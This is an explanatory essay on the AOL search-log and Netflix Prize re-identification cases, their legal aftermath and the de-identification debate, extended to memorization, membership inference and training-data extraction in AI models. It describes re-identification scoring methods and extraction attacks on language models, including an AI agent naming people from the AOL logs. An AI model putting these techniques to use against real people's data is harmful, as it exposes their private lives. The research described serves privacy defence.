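# The AOL Search Logs and the Netflix Prize as Precedents for Privacy in AI Training Data

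## AOL's release of search logs in 2006

Organisations often de-identify records about people before sharing them, by removing names and other direct identifiers, such as account names and Social Security numbers. Re-identification means linking a de-identified record to the person it describes. It depends on auxiliary information, which is anything an outsider knows or can look up about that person and match against the record.

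In 2006 two American companies, the internet provider AOL and the film-rental service Netflix, published large de-identified files about their customers, and outsiders soon identified some of the people in them. Writers on AI still cite both cases. Developers train AI models on text and other records, much of it about real people, and removing names is one obvious way to protect them. Chatbot companies also keep conversation logs that look much like search histories. AI systems can themselves identify people from de-identified records. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 40 selected histories from the AOL file, and it identified 10 people.

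### What AOL published

In the summer of 2006, AOL, which ran the fourth most used search engine in the United States, opened a public website called AOL Research to attract academic and industry researchers. Its main offering was a log of 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 user accounts, covering March 1 to May 31, 2006. These counts come from *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006), which the World Privacy Forum, a consumer-privacy group, sent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. AOL reported roughly 20 million searches and 658,000 users, about 1.5% of the people who used its search network that May.

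The Ninth Circuit's 2009 appeals ruling in *Doe 1 v. AOL LLC*, one of the later lawsuits, dates the release to July 31, while other accounts give August 4. The dates probably refer to two separate events. The site's news page recorded the new collections on July 31, and a message from AOL's research architect, Abdur Chowdhury, reached online forums around August 4, inviting "anyone with a desire to work on interesting problems" to use them.

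Each line of the file gave a number standing for the user, the text of the query, and the time of the search to the second. If the user clicked on a result, the line also gave that result's rank on the page and the domain of the website. A user who clicked on three results for one query produced three lines, which is probably why some reports counted 36 million entries instead of 20 or 21 million.

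AOL had tried to de-identify the logs. According to the law professor Paul Ohm's *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), the company replaced usernames and IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet) with a unique number for each user. It deliberately kept that number constant because researchers wanted to connect each person's searches. AOL's notes on the file suggested studying personalization and how people reword their queries, both of which require linked searches.

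The same constant number made the file risky. Take a query for landscapers in a small town. It fits anyone there with a garden. A query for somebody's surname fits anyone curious about that family. Separately the two lead nowhere, but a shared number shows that both came from one account, so the candidates shrink to the people who fit both, and every further query can shrink the group again. Suppose, with invented figures, that the town has 10,000 adults, that one in 500 has the surname, and that one in 20 lives in a housing development that also turns up in the searches. The surname leaves about 20 people and the development leaves one. (Real clues are not independent in this way, since relatives often live near each other, but the group still shrinks quickly.)

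Anyone who can link a name to a few of a user's queries can read the rest of that user's three months of searches. The World Privacy Forum gave the example of a teacher who had told a student to search for a particular subject. The teacher could find that search and its date in the file, recognise the student's number, and then read everything else the student had looked up. The group also pointed out that a website could compare AOL's time stamps with its own visitor logs. If the visitor had registered there under a real name, the site might be able to link that name to the visitor's whole AOL history.

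AOL also posted a smaller collection on the same site, containing 20,000 queries sampled at random from its search traffic in the autumn of 2004. A sample that sparse would rarely include two queries from the same person, so an outsider would have much less to combine. It could still expose someone who typed identifying details into a single query. Earlier in 2006, when the US government sought only the text of queries from Google, the judge had raised privacy unprompted, thinking of people who search for their own names.

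### How reporters reached user 4417749

Within days, bloggers were combing the logs for shocking search histories and for users they could identify. A few commentators defended AOL, arguing that nobody had yet linked a user number to a real person. On August 9, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of the New York Times identified the person behind user number 4417749.

The reporters worked from clues in the queries, which Ohm sets out, and used no special software or statistical method. A search for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, pointed to a town, and one for "homes sold in shadow lake subdivision gwinnett county georgia" pointed to a single housing development, since people tend to look up what nearby houses have sold for. The user had also searched for several people with the last name Arnold, which suggested a family. The reporters then combined these clues with other publicly available data,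 as described in *Request for Investigation and Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2006) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. That led them to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. They called her, and she confirmed that the searches were hers.

Arnold's confirmation matters more than retellings of the story usually suggest. The clues in the file made her a very good guess, but the reporters could not have been sure from the file alone. A person can research a housing development before moving there, or look up a family without belonging to it.

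Identifying her also linked her to the rest of her searches, including "numb fingers", "60 single men" and "dog that urinates on everything". In UPI's *AOL snafu disrupts Georgia woman's life* (2006), she compared the release to someone going through her mailbox, but said she had no interest in suing. In *Privacy and Search Engine Data* (2006), the law professor Anita Ramasastry noted that searches can lead to false conclusions about a person even when that person is correctly identified, since someone who searches for information on AIDS may not have it.

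Outsiders publicly identified hardly any other users. A month after the release, the trade site Search Engine Watch reported in *Class Action Lawsuit Filed Against AOL Over Search Data Release* that only one person had been positively identified. Its writer expected that others could be found, but not everyone in the file.

Privacy groups identified more people without publishing their names. EFF gave the FTC a confidential appendix that identified 10 to 15 people, according to a Washington Post story cited by the World Privacy Forum. The World Privacy Forum traced one user, probably a minor, by matching a unique name the user repeatedly searched for to a social-networking profile with photos and videos. Another user had pasted into the search box part of a password-reminder email that contained the user's name. The World Privacy Forum linked that user to a home address, a telephone number,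 a medical situation and a pediatrician.

The password case differs from Arnold's. AOL had removed identifiers from its account fields but left the query text unedited, so anything users had typed about themselves remained. EFF searched the file for patterns and found what looked like Social Security numbers in the searches of 106 users, phone numbers in those of 3,739, and street addresses in those of 4,099. Even the largest of these groups is only about 0.6% of the accounts, and many people search for phone numbers or addresses that aren't theirs. The counts show how much identifying text AOL had left in the file, but they are a poor guide to how many users an outsider could name by combining weaker clues, as the reporters did with Arnold. No one measured that share in 2006, and one public identification shows only that at least one user could be named this way.

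### AOL's apology and the surviving copies

AOL's spokesman, Andrew Weinstein, called the release "a screw up" on August 7 and apologised. He described it as an innocent attempt to help academic researchers, but said nobody had properly vetted it. He also said AOL had provided no personally identifiable data with the records, but conceded that search queries can sometimes contain such information.

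By then AOL was taking the file down, but it had lost control of the data. By about August 8 copies were circulating on BitTorrent, a network for sharing large files. A day later outside websites let anyone search the log by keyword, user number or website visited, without downloading and unpacking the 440-megabyte file.

Two weeks after the apology, AOL's chief technology officer, Maureen Govern, left the company. The San Mateo Daily Journal, citing an unnamed source, reported that AOL had also fired the researcher who released the data and the researcher's direct supervisor. The source would not say whether Govern left voluntarily; Ohm writes that she resigned. AOL's chief executive, Jonathan Miller, told employees that the staff involved had not taken their proposal to the company's privacy team. He promised to review how long AOL kept data, tighten limits on employees' access to it, and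 evaluate software that flags sensitive strings, such as 16 digits that might be a credit card number. Such software would have caught some of what EFF found, but it would not have protected Arnold, who was identified from ordinary words in her searches.

EFF filed its complaint with the FTC on August 14, and the World Privacy Forum followed two days later. Both groups called the release deceptive, because AOL's privacy policy had not warned members about it, and unfair, because members could have avoided it only by searching elsewhere. The World Privacy Forum added that people have a privacy interest in their search records even when nobody can identify them, citing a federal case about patient records. Both groups wanted AOL to notify everyone affected, but AOL's Weinstein told the news site InternetNews, in *EFF Goes After AOL*, that the company had no way of identifying the 658,000 accounts.

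### The lawsuits

On September 22, 2006, three AOL members sued in federal court in California on behalf of everyone whose data was in the file. Kasadore Ramkissoon lived in New York, and the other two, who sued anonymously as Doe 1 and Doe 2, lived in California. Their main federal claim was under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which restricts when a communications provider may knowingly disclose the contents of customers' communications or records about customers. They also brought claims under California consumer law. AOL acknowledged the disclosure but argued that the data was anonymous and that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury.

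The court never tested that defence because the parties spent years disputing where the case belonged. AOL's member agreement sent all disputes to "the courts of Virginia", and in 2007 the trial judge dismissed the case for that reason. On appeal, AOL argued that the phrase covered both state and federal courts in Virginia, while the plaintiffs argued that it covered only state courts. The plaintiffs wanted the narrower reading because Virginia's state courts do not hear consumer class actions, in which a few people sue for a whole group, and California's courts had already refused on those grounds to enforce the same clause against Californians.

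In 2009 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed with the plaintiffs. It reasoned that a federal court located in Virginia is not a court *of* Virginia, so the clause ruled out class actions altogether. AOL therefore could not enforce it against California residents bringing class claims under California consumer law.

After the plaintiffs won their appeal, Judge Saundra Brown Armstrong of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the clause still governed every other claim. Her *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion to Implement the Ninth Circuit’s Mandate* (2010) dismissed the federal privacy claim and two others, leaving the plaintiffs free to refile them in Virginia state court, where they could not proceed as a class. She called the result ironic because, if the plaintiffs had accepted AOL's reading of the clause, they could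 have brought the federal claim as a class action in a federal court in Virginia.

The California consumer claims went on for another year. In the summer of 2010, the judge let members try to prove that they were entitled to an order making AOL destroy its search records. MediaPost's *AOL Suffers Blow In Lingering 'Data Valdez' Case* explained that this ruling did not mean they would win. Both sides later agreed that, with the federal claims gone, the remaining claims should leave federal court. In *Ramkissoon v. AOL LLC* (2011), the district court dismissed those claims too, though they could still be refiled in a California court.

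Later that year another member, Sandra Landwehr, filed a class action in federal court in Virginia, the route Armstrong had described. In February 2012 a judge rejected AOL's argument that she had sued too late. The two sides went to mediation in April and signed the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2012) in December. AOL denied breaking any law and admitted no liability. The court gave final approval on May 24, 2013, so neither *Doe 1* nor *Landwehr* produced a decision on whether publishing the search logs was unlawful. Anyone who cites AOL as a precedent for AI is relying on the events and the public reaction, since the one appellate ruling concerns a clause in a membership contract.

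The settlement allowed payments to members even if nobody could identify them from the file, and larger payments if someone could. A member could claim $50 by stating, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that their searches were in the file. The payment rose to $100 if a third party had identified the member from the file, or could do so to a reasonable degree of certainty. Third parties did not include AOL employees or anyone to whom the member had revealed their own identity or searches. An identified or identifiable member who had lost more than $100 as a direct result could give up the fixed payment and go to arbitration before a retired judge. The arbitrator could award actual damages but not punitive ones, and neither side could demand documents from the other.

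AOL owed members money only on valid claims, up to a total of $5 million, and did not set that sum aside as a fund. If claims exceeded the cap, each payment would shrink. A hundred thousand claims at $50 would have reached the cap, and if all 657,426 accounts had claimed, each would have received less than $8. The cap did not cover notice costs, arbitrator's fees or lawyers' fees. Bloomberg Law's *Court OKs $7.3 Million Class Settlement With AOL* (2013) put the lawyers' fees and expenses at $931,242.52, with a further $9,900 for Landwehr.

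AOL also agreed to keep its employee privacy training and related policies for three years, though it could relax them if Microsoft, Yahoo or Google adopted less burdensome ones. Seven years after the release, outside websites might still have been hosting the file. AOL promised to make reasonable efforts to help members who had been identified from the file ask such sites to remove their searches, but it did not commit to going to court if a site refused.

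## The Netflix Prize ratings and their re-identification

Netflix released a file of real customer ratings on October 2, 2006, eight weeks after AOL apologised for publishing the search logs. The company rented out DVDs by post, and its website recommended films to customers based on their ratings. It released the file for a contest, offering $1 million to the first team that could predict customers' ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own software.

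### What Netflix published

The file contained 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, made between December 1999 and December 2005. Each entry gave a film, a rating of one to five stars, the date of the rating, and a number standing for the subscriber. Netflix (2006) described these customers in the contest rules as "randomly-chosen, anonymous" and said it had removed identifying information and assigned the numbers at random. As in the AOL file, one number linked all of a person's entries, because contestants needed each subscriber's ratings grouped together to learn that person's taste.

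Netflix addressed privacy in the frequently asked questions on the contest website. It said that even people who knew all their own ratings and dates "probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data". Its reasons were that the file was a sample of less than a tenth of the complete data and that Netflix had perturbed it, meaning that it had deliberately altered some values.

Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, two computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, circulated a first draft of their reply two weeks later. In the fuller version, *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008), they tested both reasons. They asked acquaintances for their rating histories and found two of these people in the file. At most 1 of one person's 306 ratings differed, and at most 5 of the other's 229, and the subscribers might have made those changes themselves. So the perturbation was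 slight, and two people could be found from their full ratings. Heavier perturbation would have protected subscribers better but damaged the patterns that contestants needed.

Sampling was a more serious obstacle because the file covered about one in eight of Netflix's 4 million subscribers. If a person's record had not been released, the best match might be a stranger with similar taste, so any convincing method had to detect when the right record was missing.

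### How the matching works

Narayanan and Shmatikov's method exploits sparse data, in which each person has values for only a few of many items, so hardly any two records are alike. The average subscriber in the file had rated about 209 of nearly 18,000 films, a little over 1%. To compare two subscribers, the researchers divided the number of films both had rated by the number at least one had rated. For most subscribers, no one else in the file scored above 0.5, even when the comparison ignored star ratings and dates.

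In data like this a few clues go a long way. Suppose, with invented figures, that every other record agrees with the target's record on fewer than one in ten of the target's ratings. A wrong record then has less than a 1-in-10 chance of fitting one randomly chosen clue, and less than a 1-in-100-million chance of fitting eight. Across 480,189 records, the chance that any wrong one fits all eight is below 0.5%. Narayanan and Shmatikov proved the general version. If a wrong record fits a random clue with probability below 1 − δ, and the outsider will tolerate a probability ε of a false match among N records, the number of clues that suffices is

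log(N/ε) / log(1/(1 − δ)).

Because N appears inside a logarithm, adding records to the file does very little to protect the people in it. In the hypothetical example, one extra clue would offset a tenfold increase in records.

The proof assumes that every clue roughly fits the right record. Real clues contain mistakes, so for the Netflix file the researchers used a score that still works when a few clues are wrong. For each film the outsider knows about, a candidate record gets points for a similar rating and for a similar date. The points shrink as the gap grows. A date 30 days off gets about 37% of the points for an exact match, as does a rating 1.5 stars off. The researchers then multiplied the points for each film by 1/log(*n*), where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated it, and added up the results.

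The multiplier gives films with fewer raters more influence. With natural logarithms, a film with 200 raters has a weight of 1/log(200), or about 0.19, and a film with 100,000 raters has a weight of about 0.087. A match on the first counts about 2.2 times as much as a match on the second, so a record that exactly matches only the 200-rater film will outscore one that exactly matches only two films with 100,000 raters each.

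After scoring every record, the outsider compares the best score with the second best. The outsider accepts the best record only if the gap between them is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread, and otherwise concludes that there is no match. The researchers designed this rule to address the sampling problem. They tested it by taking clues from a record, running the search, then deleting the record and searching again. With enough clues, the method usually found the record the first time and correctly returned no match the second time.

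### The simulations and the IMDb test

The paper's best-known figures come from simulations on the released file. The researchers picked records at random, drew a few ratings from each as the outsider's auxiliary information, added errors, and checked whether the method could find the original record. With eight ratings, of which two could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days, it singled out 99% of records. With two ratings and dates accurate to within 3 days, it singled out 68%. For the remaining 32%, the outsider needed about 3 more bits of information, roughly enough to choose among eight equally likely candidates.

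Dates made subscribers much easier to identify. Without them, two films were no longer enough, but an outsider who had correct information about six of eight films outside the 500 most rated could still single out 84% of subscribers. Ratings of such films were common, as 90% of subscribers had rated at least five of them.

These percentages measure how distinctive the records were. The simulation supplied the facts about each subscriber, so the percentages do not measure how often an outsider would know six or eight suitable ones. Narayanan and Shmatikov thought a chat with a colleague about films might be enough. That seems plausible for the titles, and perhaps for the opinions, but people rarely mention the date on which they rated a film.

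The researchers checked whether such facts were available in practice by using the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a website where people rate films publicly, often under their own names. IMDb's terms of service restricted automated copying, so they used only a few dozen users. Two of these users matched Netflix records. The best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the second-best for one user and 15 above for the other, while the gap for nearly all the remaining users was no more than 2.

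The researchers inferred one user's political views from the matched Netflix ratings of *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a film about Noam Chomsky, and guessed at the user's religion and attitudes to homosexuality. None of this appeared in the user's public ratings.

The two matches are very probably right, but nobody confirmed them. Narayanan and Shmatikov acknowledged that they had no "oracle" to check whether a record belonged to the IMDb user, whereas the reporters who found Thelma Arnold in the AOL file could telephone her. The 28 standard deviations measure how far one record stood out from the others in the file. Converting that into a probability that the match is correct would require further assumptions about how scores are distributed.

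Later accounts often confuse the simulations with the IMDb test. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *Netflix Cancels Contest over Privacy Concerns* (2010) that someone who knew when and how a user had rated six movies could identify "99% of people in the Netflix database". That person would need to know this about each user they wanted to identify. Quartz wrote in *Here’s why you should stay wary of anonymous data* that the research had shown that cross-referencing with IMDb could identify Netflix users and "their entire rental histories". The test matched two users, and the file contained ratings, which can omit films a customer rented and include films seen elsewhere. Narayanan and Shmatikov contributed to the confusion by also writing of learning a subscriber's "entire movie viewing history".

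An editor at the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets pointed out in a note in *Anonymity of Netflix Prize Dataset Broken* (2007) that only two of a few dozen users had matched, and suggested that the method might expose only an "extreme few" subscribers. But a few dozen people, chosen without knowing whether they used Netflix, are not enough to establish whether the share of subscribers exposed is tiny or large.

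### The lawsuit and the cancelled second contest

The researchers later recalled that Netflix had dismissed their work as "absolutely without merit". The contest continued until 2009. On August 6 of that year, the company announced a sequel with a new file that would have added customers' ages, genders and ZIP codes, which make it easier to match records to people. Ohm warned in Princeton CITP's *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder* that the plan could cost Netflix millions in fines and damages.

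Four subscribers sued Netflix in federal court in California on December 17, 2009. Their case, *Doe v. Netflix*, was based mainly on the Video Privacy Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1988 after Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork's video rentals became public. As Proskauer's *Netflix Sued for Largest Voluntary Privacy Breach to Date* (2009) explains, the Act forbids a video provider from knowingly disclosing information that "identifies a person as having requested or obtained specific video materials". It also requires providers to destroy such information within a year after they no longer need it for its original purpose. The plaintiffs accused Netflix of breaking both rules.

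One plaintiff, a lesbian mother from Ohio, sued as Jane Doe. She alleged that her film data would reveal her sexual orientation or allow others to infer it, harming her livelihood and her children's lives in their community. According to Courthouse News Service's *Class Accuses Netflix of Willful Data Breach*, the plaintiffs wanted an order stopping the second contest and at least $2,500 for each class member. That minimum would have totaled about $1.2 billion for all 480,189 subscribers in the file.

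The central legal question was whether ratings listed under a random number "identify" anybody. Netflix could argue that the file contained no names, and the plaintiffs could answer that someone with a few outside facts could find a subscriber's name. The parties settled within three months, so no court decided the question.

By then, the FTC had been questioning Netflix for months. Its staff first contacted the company on October 13, 2009, and wrote on November 3 with concerns that outsiders could re-identify customers in the new file and that releasing it might conflict with what Netflix had told customers about disclosing their information. The agency enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so the second concern did not depend on the video statute.

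FTC official Mithal (2010) closed the investigation in a letter dated March 12, 2010, after Netflix suspended the contest and made several promises. Netflix would release any future file only to researchers who agreed by contract to limits on its use, would add safeguards against re-identification, and would talk to FTC staff first. Mithal stressed that closing the case did not determine whether Netflix had broken the law. On the same day, Netflix's chief product officer, Hunt (2010), announced in *Netflix Prize Update* that the company had settled the lawsuit and abandoned the sequel. Like the AOL cases, the Netflix case produced no ruling on the release itself, although it did prevent a second release.

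Narayanan and Shmatikov had mixed feelings about this. In *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), they called it a sad day and said Netflix could have limited the new file to customers who opted in, or let contestants analyse the data through an online system without receiving a copy. The security expert Dan Kaminsky replied in the comments that no company would take up such an offer when it could keep its data to itself or hire a few vetted teams. If he was right, better evidence about re-identification would mostly reduce the data available to outside researchers.

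### The dispute over de-identification

Ohm drew the broadest legal conclusion from the two releases, writing in 2010 that "data can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both." Nearly every privacy law he examined relaxed its rules for data without names or other listed identifiers. The Netflix work suggested that no such list could be complete, since film ratings had never counted as identifiers. Ohm also argued that harm accumulates because each successful link gives outsiders more auxiliary information for the next one. He wanted lawmakers to weigh the risks of particular kinds of data and recipients, and to restrict the flow of some data even if that hindered research.

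The law professor Jane Yakowitz replied in *Tragedy of the Data Commons* (2011) that the practical risk from public research data was low and that restricting the data would sacrifice valuable research. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones objected to how people interpreted the experiments. Barth-Jones (2015) explained that a record can be unique in a published sample without being unique in the population, and that even one that is unique in the population doesn't identify anyone until someone correctly attaches a name to it.

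His objection is strong against the 99% figure, which measures only the first kind of uniqueness, but weaker against the paper as a whole. Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their threshold to detect cases in which the true record was missing, and they argued that a sparse random sample almost certainly comes from a sparse population. Their evidence for linking a distinctive record to a named person is thin, since it consists of the two IMDb matches.

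The FTC took a middle position in its nonbinding 2012 report *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change*. Under the report's three-part test, the recommended protections don't apply to data if a company takes reasonable steps to de-identify them, publicly promises not to re-identify them, and contractually forbids recipients from trying to. The last two parts govern people's conduct rather than the data, much as Netflix's promises had two years earlier, and they are hard to enforce once anyone can get a copy of the file.

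The argument resumed in 2014, when Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, published a paper subtitled *De-identification Does Work*. They noted that the researchers had re-identified "only two out of 480,189 Netflix users", or 0.0004%. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Making Perfect De-Identification the Enemy of Good De-Identification* repeated the figure.

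The 0.0004% figure uses the wrong denominator. It divides two matches by 480,189 subscribers, but Narayanan and Shmatikov looked for only a few dozen people (fifty, according to Ohm). Even if all fifty had been Netflix subscribers, a one-in-eight sample would have contained only about six of them. The two matches could therefore be a large share of the people who could have been found, or they could be luck. The researchers had explicitly warned against drawing any percentage from the test. In *No silver bullet*, Narayanan and Felten (2014) compared using the 0.0004% figure to dismissing a video of someone hacking a car's security system because only one car in a million had been hacked.

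Cavoukian made a better argument in *De-identification Protocols* (2014), written with Khaled El Emam, a specialist in de-identifying health data. The paper cited a 2011 review of 14 known re-identification attacks, only two of which had succeeded against properly de-identified data. In one of those two, the attackers correctly re-identified just 0.013% of the records. Cavoukian and El Emam argued that proper methods also alter indirect clues such as birth dates and postcodes, and come with contracts and security rules. On this view, the AOL and Netflix cases show what happens when companies de-identify data badly.

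That is persuasive for a hospital file with a handful of such fields, but much less so for film ratings, where every entry is a possible clue and blurring them all would ruin the file. Cavoukian and Castro conceded that data with very many values per person might need "tightly restricted legal agreements". Narayanan and Felten focused on this concession, since an agreement is a substitute for de-identification and, they argued, most interesting data now have this many values per person. They also pointed out that many realistic snoops, such as a spouse, a neighbour or a political rival, want to find one particular person and already know a good deal about them.

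Their other main objection was that risk estimates depend on guesses about what outsiders know. El Emam's team had prepared insurance records for another prediction contest, the Heritage Health Prize, and put the probability of re-identifying a person at 0.84%. The team assumed that an outsider would not know the order of a patient's medical events. Narayanan, whom the organisers had hired to attack the file, assumed instead that the outsider knew the year of each visit, and got figures as high as 12.5%. He still thought El Emam's team had done as well as anyone could, and there seemed to be no large public databases that an outsider could match against the file.

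Castro replied in ITIF's *Meet the New "De-Identification Deniers"* (2014) by comparing the two critics to Lord Kelvin, who had declared flying machines impossible. Barth-Jones was more helpful that same summer, observing in *Does de-identification work or not?* (2014) that the answer depends on what one means by "working". Much of the disagreement is about that definition. De-identification can make a typical person in a file less likely to be named, while failing to protect someone whose colleague goes looking for them.

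Neither side could say how often people try to re-identify records in released data. Researchers publish their attacks, but a jealous spouse or a data broker has no reason to. Lundberg, Narayanan and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy, ethics, and data access*, admitted that nobody knows the real frequency, so a short list of published attacks is weak evidence that the danger is small. In 2017 they ran a prediction contest with de-identified records on 4,242 American families, many of them disadvantaged. They considered differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result, but judged it impractical for their contest. Instead they attacked their own file, found that many families were unique in it, modified the data, and made participants apply for access.

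A company that publishes a dataset must also consider outsiders who may later try to identify people in it. Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015) argued in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* that released data become more vulnerable over time, because methods improve and new auxiliary information appears while old copies stay in circulation.

In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a retrospective written a decade later, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) saw a modest role for de-identification. Inside a company, alongside access controls and audits, it can "keep honest people honest" by reducing the temptation for employees to look up someone they know. They also wanted to reverse the burden of proof for claims that data are anonymous. Privacy advocates usually have to demonstrate an attack before anyone doubts such a claim, and by then the file may be public. Narayanan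 and Shmatikov would require data holders to show first that nobody can link the data to individuals.

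## Memorization in AI models and how far the precedents apply

AOL and Netflix published records, whereas an AI developer normally withholds its training records and offers the public a model computed from them. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. The developer then publishes the parameters or lets people send the model text and read its replies. Anyone who downloaded the AOL file could read every user's searches in it directly. People using a language model can't browse its training records this way, so the threat to privacy depends first on how much of those records an outsider can extract from the model.

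### From records to models

Five years after the Netflix release, Narayanan and Shmatikov co-wrote *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011), a study of lists such as Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought". These lists pool the purchases of many customers and name none of them, but they change as people buy things. The paper showed that an outsider who already knew some of a person's purchases could infer others from those changes. To test this at scale, the researchers built a recommender much like Amazon's and ran it on the Netflix Prize ratings. For sufficiently active users, they inferred 4.5% of transactions with 90% accuracy. On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, they could make 58 inferences per user with 50% accuracy, or 6 with 90% accuracy.

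Like the Netflix matching, the method worked best on unpopular items. But the researchers called it fundamentally different from re-identification, because the outsider never sees a customer's record. The outsider starts with a known person and learns new facts about them.

Shmatikov then helped extend the idea to machine-learning models in general. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. This is possible because models often respond differently to records they were trained on. The researchers used commercial services from Google and Amazon to train models on sets of 10,000 shopping records. The attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's models and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. On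 models trained on Texas hospital records, it was over 70%.

The fact that someone's record was in the training data can itself be a secret. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was used learns the diagnosis. However, the outsider must already have the record, and these accuracy figures come from tests in which half the records were in the training data. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 100,000 are in the training data, and that the method is right 70% of the time both for them and for everyone else. It would flag 70 of the 100 and 29,970 other people, so only about 0.2% of the people flagged would be in the training data.

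Text-writing models raised a more direct worry, that they might repeat private details from their training data. Memorization is a model's retention of particular training examples, as opposed to general patterns such as grammar. Extraction means recovering those examples through the model's outputs or parameters. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, measured memorization by planting invented secrets in training text. In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. They then ranked all the billion nine-digit numbers by how probable the model made each one in that sentence, and calculated

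exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret).

A secret in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1, and one ranked first among a billion candidates has an exposure of about 30. The planted number ranked first, and the model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

Planted secrets are artificial, so the researchers also trained models on emails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator had made public. Six employees' emails contained ten credit card and Social Security numbers, and the researchers extracted three of them. The results for Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, were more reassuring. It was trained on billions of word sequences and showed no measurable memorization of a planted phrase that was very rare among them. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times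 became only about 1,000 times as probable as a random alternative, still far too little for extraction.

### What makes extraction more likely

These models were tiny by current standards. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests on commercial models, mostly using books that an earlier study had found to be highly memorized by Llama 3.1 70B, whose parameters Meta has published. The researchers counted only long blocks of nearly word-for-word text. In a few cases they recovered entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic. For everything else, they claimed only that the extracted passages were in the training data.

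A model cannot reproduce a whole book by coincidence, so at least one commercial model had memorized very long documents. But this is weak evidence about ordinary documents, because the researchers chose books they expected models to have memorized. A famous book probably appears in the training data many times, in copies and quotations, while a private person's forum post may appear once.

Repetition in the training data makes memorization much more likely. A translation model that Carlini and colleagues tested had fully memorized a planted sentence once it appeared four times. Larger models also tend to memorize more personal data. Stopping training before a model fits its training data too closely may not prevent memorization, which Carlini and colleagues found began early. They also found that standard methods for preventing such overfitting did not stop extraction.

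The privacy risk also depends on how much access people have to the model. The 2018 tests relied on the probabilities a model assigns to possible continuations, which a chatbot need not show. Publishing the model's parameters reveals those probabilities and lets users bypass any output filter the developer has added. Filtering the training text helps, but secrets with typos or in unfamiliar formats get through. Carlini and colleagues' automatic filter for likely secrets missed some.

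### Testing the argument from 2006

Some of those who cite the Netflix research treat records and models separately, as Calandrino and colleagues did in 2011. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, cites the Netflix paper in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) to support a warning that errors in a dataset may not stop outsiders from linking records. The guidelines discuss AI models separately, under inference.

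Applying the lesson of 2006 to models therefore requires a further argument. Its premises come from critics of de-identification, who held that removing names does not make data anonymous, that rare details identify people, that outside knowledge keeps growing, and that nobody can take back released data. These critics were writing about released files, so each premise needs checking against the evidence on models.

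Removing names fails to protect privacy in AI models much as it failed in the AOL logs. The Enron numbers were in the body of the emails, so deleting the sender's name would not have removed them. But much web text has never had its names removed. If a model has memorized a news story about someone's arrest, the story already names the person, so no re-identification is needed. The weakness of name removal matters most when a developer has de-identified private text, such as medical notes, and relies on that as protection.

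In the Netflix file, an obscure film did more to identify a subscriber than a popular one, and an unusual fact in a model's output can still point to one person. But a model is less likely to retain a passage that appeared only once in a very large training set. In a model trained on the web, a person whose details appear on hundreds of pages may therefore be more exposed than someone whose details appear once. This protection is weaker when the training set is small. A model trained on 5 megabytes of news memorized a single planted sentence, and a hospital that trains a model on its own notes may be closer to that case than to Smart Compose.

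Outside knowledge matters for models too, because it helps an outsider decide what to ask and check the answer. Researchers recovered short numbers from small models in 2018 and entire books from a commercial one by 2026. Extraction methods keep improving while a published model's parameters stay the same, so a failed extraction test is reassuring only about the methods used. The EDPB similarly says that anonymous data of any kind become personal again if identification becomes likely enough, so it recommends periodic reassessment.

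A developer that publishes a model's parameters loses control of them once people have copied them, as AOL did with its search logs. If the developer instead runs the model on its own computers, it can add filters, retrain the model or withdraw it, although it cannot retrieve what people have already extracted.

The analogy also fails because the outsider obtains a different kind of information. A row in the Netflix file was a subscriber's real record, apart from a few altered ratings, but the outsider had to work out whose it was. A model may supply the name at once, but it can also invent a plausible address or illness, so the outsider cannot be sure the details are true. Coverage also differs, since attempts to extract seven of the ten Enron numbers failed even with small models.

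### Differential privacy

An extraction test covers only the methods that somebody has tried. Differential privacy limits what any method can achieve, however much the outsider knows. It compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Training involves chance, so an algorithm A could produce many different models from either dataset. The algorithm is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

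Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) give stronger protection. Suppose, for illustration, that training without one woman's record has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model from which an outsider could, by coincidence, extract her phone number. If ε is 1 and δ is one in a billion, including her record can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million. If ε is 10, with the same δ, the limit is about 2.2%.

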